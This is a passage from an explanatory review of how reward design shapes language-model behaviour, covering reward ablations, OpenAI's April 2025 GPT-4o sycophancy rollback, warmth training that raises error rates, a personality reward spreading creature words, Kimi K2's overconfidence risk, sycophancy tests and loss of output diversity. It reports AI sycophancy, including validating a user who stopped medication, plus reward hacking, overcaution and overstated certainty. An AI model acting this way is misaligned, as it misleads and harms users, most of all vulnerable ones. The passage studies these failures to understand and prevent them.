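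The second reward was coverage, a score for including the points that a rubric lists for the question. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on grounding alone, coverage alone, and an equal mix of the two. In early runs on grounding alone, the DeepSeek model's answers became much shorter within a few steps, so the researchers added a penalty for very short answers to every run.

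Rewarding Qwen for only one quality seems to have damaged the other. Rewarding only grounding raised the share of fully supported answers from 21 to 41 per cent, but average coverage fell from 0.46 to 0.33 and the average number of claims fell from 16.0 to 11.7. Rewarding only coverage raised the average number of claims to 36.0 and lowered the share of fully supported answers to 10 per cent.

The fall in coverage is less clear in the results for each test. The table averages the scores from two judges.

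| Coverage on Qwen3-4B | Base model | Grounding alone | Coverage alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| LongFact | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| FActScore, with sources | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| FActScore, without sources | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

About 70 per cent of the average fall comes from the last test, in which the policy had to write about people from memory. Leaving coverage out of the reward can't explain that result, because coverage fell just as much in the policies trained to improve it. On two of the other three tests, coverage held steady or rose slightly without any reward for it. Leaving it out therefore did hurt Qwen on FACTS Grounding, where users ask about a supplied document, but the overall damage is much smaller than the average suggests.

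The DeepSeek policy lost more coverage. With grounding as the only reward, its average fell from 0.36 to either 0.16 or 0.22. The paper's summary and detailed results give different values, apparently because one of them swaps the figures for two of the rewards.

Adding coverage to the grounding reward reduced the share of fully supported answers on Qwen from 41 to 26 per cent. On DeepSeek, the share stayed at about 50 per cent while coverage rose to 0.46. Wang and colleagues attribute the trade-off between grounding and coverage to the reward rather than to the model, but the DeepSeek result suggests that some models can satisfy both rewards at once. Adding coverage also halved the weight on grounding, which may account for part of the drop on Qwen. Changing one term of a weighted reward usually changes the relative influence of the others, so a single pair of runs can't fully separate the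 effect of rewarding coverage from the effect of giving grounding less weight.

### Removals with mixed effects

Other recent ablations found that removing one score can help some qualities and harm others. *LiveThinking* (2025) trained a model to answer questions during livestreams, with rewards for correctness, helpfulness and brevity. Without the helpfulness reward, the model became overcautious and scored 87.3 on correctness, compared with 91.5 with it. Adding the brevity reward improved both correctness and helpfulness, so the three qualities mostly supported one another.

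*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) removed each of five components from a reward for using software tools. Removing the component that scored the quality of the arguments the policy passed to a tool lowered performance by 4.2 points on one test but raised it on another. The paper attributes the rise to the policy making tool calls more freely. Whether the removal did harm depends on which test matters more to the developer.

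*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares two policies trained to write research plans. One was rewarded on both general criteria and criteria specific to each prompt, and the other on the general criteria only. Judges preferred the first policy's plans in 85.3 per cent of comparisons on soundness but only 16.2 per cent on feasibility. Dropping the specific criteria seems to have made the plans more feasible, perhaps because a plan with fewer requirements to meet is easier to carry out.

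Removing several scores at once gives less information than removing one at a time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a policy collapsed into excessive tool use when its reward kept only the F1 score and dropped all the auxiliary terms. This is strong evidence that the auxiliary terms mattered together, but it doesn't show which of them prevented the collapse. The paper treats its account of what each term does as a hypothesis because some of the runs that remove one term at a time are unfinished.

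### Qualities that nobody has listed

Researchers can remove a quality from a reward only if they have a way to measure it, so leave-one-out tests cannot directly examine a quality that nobody thought to include. Work on machine translation gives some idea of how developers find such qualities. *Mending the Holes* (2026) first rewarded a translation model using only an automatic estimate of translation quality, and the model often wrote in the wrong language. Adding a language check fixed that problem, but the model then tended to over-translate. Adding a third score, for how well the words of the translation matched those of the original, gave the best results on both of the paper's measures. Someone who tested only for the wrong language might have thought the two-score reward was complete.

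Adding another score to the reward does not always improve the model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026), a policy translating between Tibetan and Chinese mixed the two languages until the researchers rewarded it for using the right one. Adding a reward for the translation's surface form then made its meaning less faithful to the original.

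These experiments are also a poor guide to how often an unlisted quality declines, because researchers tend to choose qualities they already suspect of competing with the rest of the reward, such as detail and accuracy. The share of unlisted qualities that improve along with the measured ones could be higher or lower than in these experiments.

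## Sycophancy that release tests did not track

Developers can also include a quality in their written aims but not test for it before release. OpenAI discouraged sycophancy, the tendency to please users by flattering them or agreeing with them when they are wrong, in the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. But in April 2025 it released a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was noticeably more sycophantic than the one it replaced.

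### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's fullest account of its April update. OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, the information ChatGPT keeps about a user from earlier conversations.

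The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

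The update did well in most checks before release. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but none of its release evaluations tracked sycophancy.

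The A/B test was poorly suited to finding sycophancy. It measured side-by-side preferences, patterns of use, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and the new reward signal came from the same kind of votes. If users tend to approve of flattery, a more flattering model earns a higher reward in training and then a better result in the test.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, although none explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Their impression was an informal version of the rubric-free comparison that Mahmoud and colleagues used on medical answers. OpenAI chose to rely on the good test results over this impression and released the update. It later called that the wrong decision.

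### What the public evidence shows about the cause

OpenAI states as fact that it added the new signal, that the evaluations looked good, and that it had no release test for sycophancy. It is less certain about why the model changed. Its "early assessment" is that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user votes "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

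The covariance formula from the section on theory shows how small changes to a reward could combine in this way. Let $q$ be the policy's willingness to correct a mistaken user. If the reward is a weighted sum of signals $r_k$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(q, r) = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(q, r_k)$$

Suppose the primary signal contributes +0.10 to this sum and each of three new signals contributes −0.04. Adding any one of them leaves the total at +0.06, so training still favours correction. Adding all three brings it to −0.02, so training favours agreement. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out fresher data and memory, which are part of OpenAI's explanation but are not reward signals.

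If OpenAI is right, the primary signal in its reward responded to resistance to flattery, but had too little influence after the update, as in the proxies that Cross and colleagues analysed.

OpenAI's other statements do not establish the cause. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published earlier the same week, attributes the problem to an emphasis on immediate feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Georgetown Law also cites Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The Sunday change to the system prompt reduced much of the harm, but that does not show that the original prompt caused it, because new instructions can also suppress behavior learned in training.

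The Georgetown brief claims more than its evidence supports. It quotes OpenAI as noting that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" but leaves out OpenAI's "we believe". It also calls the result an example of reward hacking and lists departures from OpenAI's safety teams and shorter safety testing as part of the explanation. Both came before the update, but that does not show that they changed the model's behaviour.

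A leave-one-out test would give better evidence of how the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal affected sycophancy. OpenAI could train the same model without that signal, keep the other changes, and measure sycophancy in both versions. Georgetown Law reported that, as of late July 2025, the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

The gap in monitoring is therefore better documented than the fault in the reward. A good sycophancy test could have stopped the release, whatever caused the change. OpenAI said it would add such tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good.

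### Fine-tuning toward warmth

A controlled experiment provides some evidence that making a model more pleasant can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models (Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o) to answer more warmly and compared them with the originals.

The experiment fine-tuned models toward one trait by training them to imitate sample answers, with no reward signals to weight or omit. It can show that warmth and accuracy are connected in these models, but not that a particular reward caused the GPT-4o incident.

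For the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o write warmer versions of 3,667 model replies from 1,617 real conversations. The instructions asked for empathy, reassurance, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, and required every factual detail to stay the same. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals to check that the facts had not changed.

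The researchers scored a text's warmth by how much more likely it is after words such as "My friend said" than after words such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the fine-tuned models' answers warmer. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models saved after the second pass.

The test questions had clear right answers and covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories and other disinformation (Disinfo), and medicine (MedQA). The models answered in free text. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human labels. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent. Warmth training raised them by an average of 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA.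 The abstract gives larger increases of 10 to 30 points, which probably describe individual models on the harder versions of the questions.

In the harder versions, the researchers added a sentence about the user's feelings, their relationship with the model, or how much the answer mattered. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals, after adjustment for differences between models and tasks.

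| Addition to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| How much the answer matters | 7.4 |
| Relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |

The gap in reliability between the warm models and the originals grew by 60 per cent when users expressed sadness, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. The warm models were therefore least reliable, compared with the originals, for the users who seemed most vulnerable. Admiration narrowed the gap, so the warm models were not simply responding more strongly to every personal remark.

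Both versions of each model made more errors when the question included a false belief, such as a user's guess that London is the capital of France. The warm versions' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals' on these questions, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. The gap was already 6.8 points on the unmodified questions, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect a greater tendency to follow the user's mistake.

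Standard capability tests showed almost none of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests at similar rates to the originals. A developer who ran only these tests would have concluded that the training changed little besides the models' manner.

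Longer answers cannot explain the errors here, though they partly could in the medical rubric experiments. Warm answers were shorter than the originals, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and adjusting for length reduced the overall increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

Fine-tuning itself does not seem to be the cause either. The researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold, direct style. The models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. Asking the original models for warmth through a system prompt also lowered accuracy, but the drop was smaller and less consistent.

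The cold-style comparison makes warmth the likely cause, but does not show which part of it matters. The two styles may differ in more than warmth, and the instruction to validate feelings may have taught the models to validate beliefs as well. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations that models learn from, or that raters have rewarded warmth over correctness. They also note that messages combining a personal disclosure with a factual question may be rare, so their tests could overstate the everyday risk. They propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but did not test whether this preserves both.

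### A personality reward that spread creature words

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later incident in which OpenAI traced an unwanted habit in its models to a specific reward signal. The models had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, "goblin" appeared 175 per cent more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52 per cent more often. No evaluation score had dropped. OpenAI noticed the habit because users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen the words asked for a count.

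ChatGPT then let users choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of all answers but contained 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". The word appeared about 78 times as often per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI looked for the cause by comparing answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers with those words, so it was partly rewarding word choice.

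The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI applied the personality reward only when that prompt was present, but during training the words increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Training on the model's own answers may have helped spread them. A model fine-tuned on answers that contain a verbal habit produces it more often, and those answers can enter the next set of training data. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

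OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never included the Nerdy personality. The effects of a faulty reward may therefore remain in data that developers reuse, even after they remove the reward.

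This explanation is better supported than the one for the GPT-4o update, because the paired comparisons show that the reward favoured the words. However, OpenAI did not report an otherwise identical training run without that reward. The spread also matters for sycophancy, because a reward for warmth in one optional personality could affect answers to users who never chose that personality.

### A rule against praise and its side effect

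Developers can also add criteria against flattery to the reward. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a rubric that does this. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, Kimi K2 acts as its own judge during training, and the reward comes from comparing pairs of its answers against several sets of criteria. Moonshot updates the judge throughout training with results from tasks that have checkable answers.

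Two prescriptive rules are meant to prevent reward hacking. An answer must not begin by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good. A broader criterion penalises unwarranted flattery anywhere in the answer. Another criterion favours concise, relevant answers that make a single clear choice when the user asks for one.

The report acknowledges that this rubric may favour answers that sound confident, even when a question is ambiguous or subjective, because the rules discourage disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong" and the rubric rewards decisive recommendations. As a result, the model "may occasionally overstate certainty". The published list of prescriptive rules does not ban hedging, so either the list is incomplete or the judge applies the ban on self-assessment broadly.

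Suppose a user describes a mole and asks whether it is harmless. A model could answer that it is, or that it is probably harmless, but a description is not enough to be sure and a doctor should look at it if it changes. Neither answer flatters the user, but the first is shorter and more decisive, so it could score higher under criteria like Kimi K2's, even though the second states the uncertainty correctly. Those criteria omit calibration, which is how well a model's expressed confidence matches how often it is right.

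Moonshot described overconfidence as a risk of its rubric but reported no measurement of it. Other parts of the training may limit it, such as a separate judge that checks individual sentences for factual claims the supplied context does not support. But that judge helps little when the model answers from memory. Kimi K2 answered 31.0 per cent of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a difficult test of short factual answers, so it would often have good reason to express doubt. Moonshot could test whether the rubric causes overconfidence by training a second model without the criteria that discourage hedging and comparing how often each model's confident claims are true.

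The rule against opening compliments is also much narrower than the problem it addresses. A model can follow it and still agree with a user who says London is the capital of France. Even the broader criterion concerns praise, so it may not penalize an answer that adopts the user's mistake in a neutral tone.

### Current measures of sycophancy

Developers now report tests for sycophancy, and the results suggest large improvements. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on the benchmark-collecting site Wizwand, lists a prevalence score of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the standard version of GPT-5 and 4 for its reasoning version. Lower scores are better, and these are reductions of 64 and 72 per cent. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* gives preliminary reductions for the standard version of 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among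 paying users. Measuring sycophancy directly in live use corrects a weakness of the April 2025 A/B test, which relied on whether users liked the answers.

Anthropic reports a similar change. According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online fact-checking note, its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic used Petri, a tool in which one model holds test conversations with another and a judge model scores the results. The scores come from Anthropic's own tests and are relative to an older model, so they don't show how often the newer models still flatter users. They also can't be compared with other companies' scores.

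System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, also cover sycophancy. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes it in the alignment assessment, which looks for unwanted behaviour more generally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes assessments of user wellbeing and honesty alongside the alignment assessment. This coverage makes companies less likely to release a model without any check for sycophancy, but a good result applies only to the forms tested.

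Tests built on false factual claims would miss sycophancy about personal conduct, which has no reference answers to check against. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports a study in *Science* with 2,405 participants. Language models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, including actions that involved deception, harm to others or breaking the law. A single conversation with a sycophantic model reduced participants' willingness to apologise or resolve a conflict by up to 28 per cent. Giving the model a neutral, machine-like tone did not reduce the effect. This suggests that the harm comes from the approval itself, which a rule against compliments would not prevent.

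Short, neutral test questions could also make a model look better than it is. In the warmth study, the accuracy gap was 60 per cent larger when users expressed sadness. There is reason to test models with stored information about the user, since OpenAI observed that memory sometimes worsens sycophancy. There is also reason to test long conversations, where a model may gradually give in to the user, since OpenAI admitted that it overlooked how interactions change over time.

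The graders are another possible weakness. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, objects that most of that card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. If the grader and the model it evaluates both approve too readily, the grader may fail to penalize sycophantic answers. Human graders would not necessarily solve this, because the users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the sycophantic version. In its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cautioned more generally that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

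Some sycophancy can't be seen in a single answer. Suppose two flatmates quarrel about cleaning, and each separately asks a model who is right. If the model sides with whoever is asking, each reply may look reasonable on its own, and a developer would notice the problem only by comparing them. A test could describe the same dispute from both sides and count how often the model's judgement changes with the speaker.

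## Loss of diversity, which no score of a single answer can show

In the flatmates' quarrel, a developer can find the fault only by comparing two answers. Measuring diversity, meaning how much a policy's answers to the same prompt differ, always requires such a comparison. Suppose many people ask for a metaphor about time. One policy always compares time to a river, while another uses a river in half its answers and a weaver in the rest. If the two metaphors are equally clear, apt and original, the policies get identical scores on every quality. Scoring more qualities won't distinguish them, because each score still describes a single answer.

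In the extreme case, which researchers call mode collapse, a policy concentrates on a few high-scoring answers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that no metric applied to one output at a time can detect this, because each repeated answer is good on the measured qualities.

If a reward lacks a score for accuracy, developers can add one, but adding a score for originality would not restore diversity. A judge that sees only one answer can only assess whether that answer is unusual compared with other writing, so the policy could score well by giving everyone the same unusual metaphor.

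### How small differences in reward become large differences in frequency

As described in the section on theory, training with a KL penalty should leave each answer with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ times its probability in the reference model.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this by differentiating the penalised reward with respect to each answer's probability, while requiring the probabilities to sum to one. Dividing the expression for one answer by the expression for another gives their odds:

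$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the base model writes two answers equally often, and their rewards are 0.80 and 0.85. In a rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria, that is a difference of one criterion.

| Policy | Chance of the better answer | Average reward | Chance that two users get different answers |
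|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 0.825 | 50% |
| Trained, $\beta = 0.05$ | 73% | 0.837 | 39% |
| Trained, $\beta = 0.01$ | 99% | 0.850 | 1% |

The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches it sees only improvement. Complete collapse, where the model always gives the better answer, would raise the reward by 0.025 over the base model and incur a KL penalty of $\beta \ln 2$. That penalty is larger than the gain at $\beta = 0.05$, where it is 0.035, but smaller at $\beta = 0.01$, where it is 0.007.

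The same arithmetic applies to differences of taste. If 55 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, the standard reward model fitted to their choices scores A higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.20. At $\beta = 1$ the trained policy would write A 55 per cent of the time, matching the split in opinion, but at $\beta = 0.05$ it would write A 98 per cent of the time. The policy then nearly eliminates the answer that 45 per cent of people prefer, even though the reward model measured their preferences correctly.

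In the ideal trained policy, answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the base model, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the base model writes one good answer nine times as often as another, so does the ideal policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers, tend to make training aim for a concentrated policy. When rewards are equal, the concentration comes from the base model and training fails to correct it. Actual training can narrow the policy further than the formula predicts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that learned policies often settle on a few solutions even when others earn the same reward.

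### Raters' preference for typical text

Human ratings may favour common answers even when the alternatives are equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They model the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\epsilon$ is noise, and $\alpha$ is how strongly raters favour text that the base model finds probable. Among answers that are equally useful, the ideal trained policy then satisfies

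$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If the base model tells one joke twice as often as an equally funny one, $\gamma = 2$ raises the odds to 4 to 1, and $\gamma = 5$ raises them to 32 to 1.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. The answers in each pair shared a prompt and a correctness rating. They tested whether the answer with the higher probability per token also had the higher helpfulness rating, and estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from another.

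Raters found more probable answers more helpful, but the estimates don't show that familiarity was the reason. Zhang and colleagues treat correctness as the answer's true usefulness, but two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or relevance, and the clearer one may also be more probable. Some of the measured bias could therefore be a reasonable preference for better writing. The effect on diversity is the same either way, because a policy trained on these ratings learns to favour probable text.

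Their remedy requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in meaning as direct requests did and raised human evaluation scores by 25.7 per cent. It recovered 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity. When asked directly to name a US state, models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. But the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet listed for all 50 states closely matched how often each appears in a large body of training text. Reward training evidently left many alternatives in the model but made them rare in replies to ordinary requests.

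*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a more severe version of this gap. When the researchers asked models to choose evenly among several options, more than 94 per cent of calls returned the same option. On some tasks the favoured option led by more than 14 nats, or odds of over a million to one. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, cannot correct so large a lead, because at a temperature of 2 the odds would still be about 1,100 to 1.

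### Preference training and three measures of diversity

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran one of the early controlled comparisons in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMa 7B to summarise Reddit posts by imitating sample summaries, then trained the resulting model further by RLHF with $\beta = 0.05$. Each model wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, and the researchers scored each set of 16 in three ways.

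- **Distinct n-grams** counts the different runs of one to five words in the set, with a correction for length. It measures variety of wording.
- **Embedding distance** converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts the average similarity between summaries from 1.
- **NLI diversity** uses a model trained to recognise when one sentence implies or contradicts another. More contradictions and fewer implications give a higher score.

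RLHF improved the quality of the summaries, as judged by GPT-4, but made them much less diverse in wording and in embedding distance. NLI diversity did not differ meaningfully. The policy apparently lost much of its variety in phrasing and emphasis without becoming more consistent in what it claimed.

Measures of diversity can disagree because some respond to wording and others to meaning. "The library should open on Sundays" and "The library should not open on Sundays" contradict each other but share almost all their words. "Time is a river" expresses the same idea as "Hours flow past like a stream", with almost no words in common. A count of distinct words could therefore mislead a developer who wants varied ideas.

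Some measures described as diversity don't compare answers with each other. *Policy Split* (2026) uses an n-gram score that divides the number of different word pairs in each answer by its total number of word pairs, then adds the results for eight answers. Eight copies of an answer that never repeats a word pair would get the highest possible score. The paper's other measure, self-BLEU diversity, would give the eight copies zero because it measures how much each answer overlaps with the rest.

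Kirk and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 1.0 and found that stronger penalties produced summaries that were less diverse and generally worse. The formula predicts that a stronger penalty will instead preserve diversity by keeping the policy closer to the base model. The policies had probably not reached the optimum that the formula describes. The formula explains why a reward can narrow a policy, but developers can't rely on it to choose a value of $\beta$ that will preserve diversity.

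The results also varied by task, and early tests on general instructions showed no meaningful change in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, work poorly on long answers, and that RLHF's longer answers make the comparison even less reliable.

### Similar answers within and between models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested a much wider range of requests. They chose 100 open-ended questions from real conversations and had each of 25 models answer every question 50 times. For each model and question, they computed the average similarity between the embeddings of the 50 answers, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases.

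Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced identical sentences when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Switching to another model may therefore add less variety than a user expects.

These models had already finished training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the similarity came from their rewards. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the overlap between models may come from shared training data or from training on other models' answers.

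The threshold of 0.8 is also hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated questions have similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but two answers to the same question share a topic and often a format, even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, and found that between 20 and 32 per cent exceeded 0.8. Pairs from the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so a shared prompt does not explain all of the similarity. Nobody collected human answers to the same questions, which would show how much similarity is normal.

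A dispute over one example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Jiang and colleagues plotted answers to "Write a metaphor about time" in two dimensions and saw two main groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 2,150 answers to a nearly identical prompt from 43 of the same models. Three clustering methods divided those answers into 42, 5 and 4 groups. But when Schaeffer and colleagues checked what each answer compared time to, they found that 90.2 per cent used a river and only 3.3 per cent used weaving.

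The two-group description was therefore wrong, though the answers were even more concentrated than it implied. The clustering methods found extra groups partly because answers that share a central image can still differ in wording and detail. Measures of spread also conflict. Schaeffer and colleagues tested newer models on 12 topics, and the answers about time were the least diverse by average similarity within each model but among the most diverse by two measures of how many directions the answers vary in.

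For a request such as a metaphor about time, counting ideas is easier to interpret than an embedding score, but the result depends on what counts as one answer. The newer models' 750 answers were as varied as if they had used about 6.2 images equally often. But some of those answers listed several metaphors, and among the 617 that gave only one, the figure fell to 1.9.

### Rewards for a group of answers

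A reward can measure diversity if developers compute it over several answers to the same prompt. GRPO already generates such a group of answers, so the main extra work is comparing them. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) does this for a model that rewrites training examples. It measures the group's diversity in embedding space, then rewards each rewrite for how much it adds to that diversity.

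A simpler version could count ideas. Suppose a group contains three river metaphors, each with a reward of 0.85, and one weaver metaphor with a reward of 0.80. Removing one river still leaves two ideas, so the rivers get no bonus, but removing the weaver leaves only one, so the weaver gets a bonus of, say, 0.10. That raises its total to 0.90, and training makes it more common. If weavers later outnumber rivers three to one, the lone river gets the bonus instead. A criterion for originality cannot adjust in this way because it scores one answer at a time.

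The bonus lowers average quality. An even split between answers worth 0.85 and 0.80 has an average reward of 0.825, which is 0.025 less than always giving the better one. If the second answer were worth only 0.40, the split would lower the average by 0.225. A bonus without a minimum standard would also reward nonsense, since nonsense differs from everything else in the group. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* therefore compares only the rewrites that stay faithful to the task, and gives no diversity reward when fewer than two qualify.

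GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the reward so that the ideal policy spreads its probability over all the good answers. Setting the odds in the earlier formula to 1 shows how much extra reward a rare answer needs:

$$r(b) - r(a) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}$$

If the base model writes $a$ nine times as often as $b$, and $\beta$ is 0.05, then $b$ needs 0.11 more reward than $a$ to be equally likely after training. Their method, MARA, adds this kind of correction to the reward for good answers that the base model rarely writes, using a more common good answer as the reference. They report greater diversity with no loss of quality, both for language models and for a model that designs molecules. This is consistent with the trade-off in the metaphor example, because MARA treats every answer above a threshold as good enough. A developer who cares about the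 difference between 0.80 and 0.85 still has to accept some lower-scoring answers to get variety.

Rubric training doesn't necessarily reduce diversity either. *RISE-RL* (2026) gives the policy guidance from the rubric during training, keeps the guided answers that score well on the complete rubric, and puts more weight on good behaviour that the policy would rarely show without guidance. It reports a 5.8 per cent increase in output diversity on creative writing. That figure describes the full method, so it doesn't show how much diversity an ordinary rubric reward would remove. Measuring that loss would require comparing repeated answers from the base model with those from a policy trained on the plain rubric, using the same diversity measure.

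### When narrowing is useful and when it does harm

Training is meant to narrow a model's answers to some extent, so low diversity is a fault only when the task calls for more variety. A model that gives five different values for the work done around a circle is worse than one that always gives the correct value. Even on an open question, a person who asks once usually benefits from the answer with the highest reward, if the reward is sound. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares models' answers with a target distribution and finds that some models' answers are too varied.

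Many requests call for some diversity. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 35,000 short English questions from real conversations, and it classed 75 per cent as open-ended, meaning they had more than one acceptable answer. Fifteen per cent of the open-ended questions asked for ideas or brainstorming, and a user who asks for ten suggestions gains little from ten versions of the same one.

Other losses are visible only when comparing the work of many users. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites research by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

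The loss is more serious when the purpose is to measure the spread of answers. Some researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents, calling the model once for each imagined person. If a population is evenly divided but the model gives the same reply 94 per cent of the time, the simulated survey shows near-unanimity. Each reply is plausible for some respondent, so checking the replies one by one would not reveal the error.

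Diversity also matters during training, even for questions with one right answer. If a narrowed policy makes the same mistake in every answer of a GRPO group, it gets no signal from that group towards the correct answer.

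## Attribute heads that mostly report one general signal

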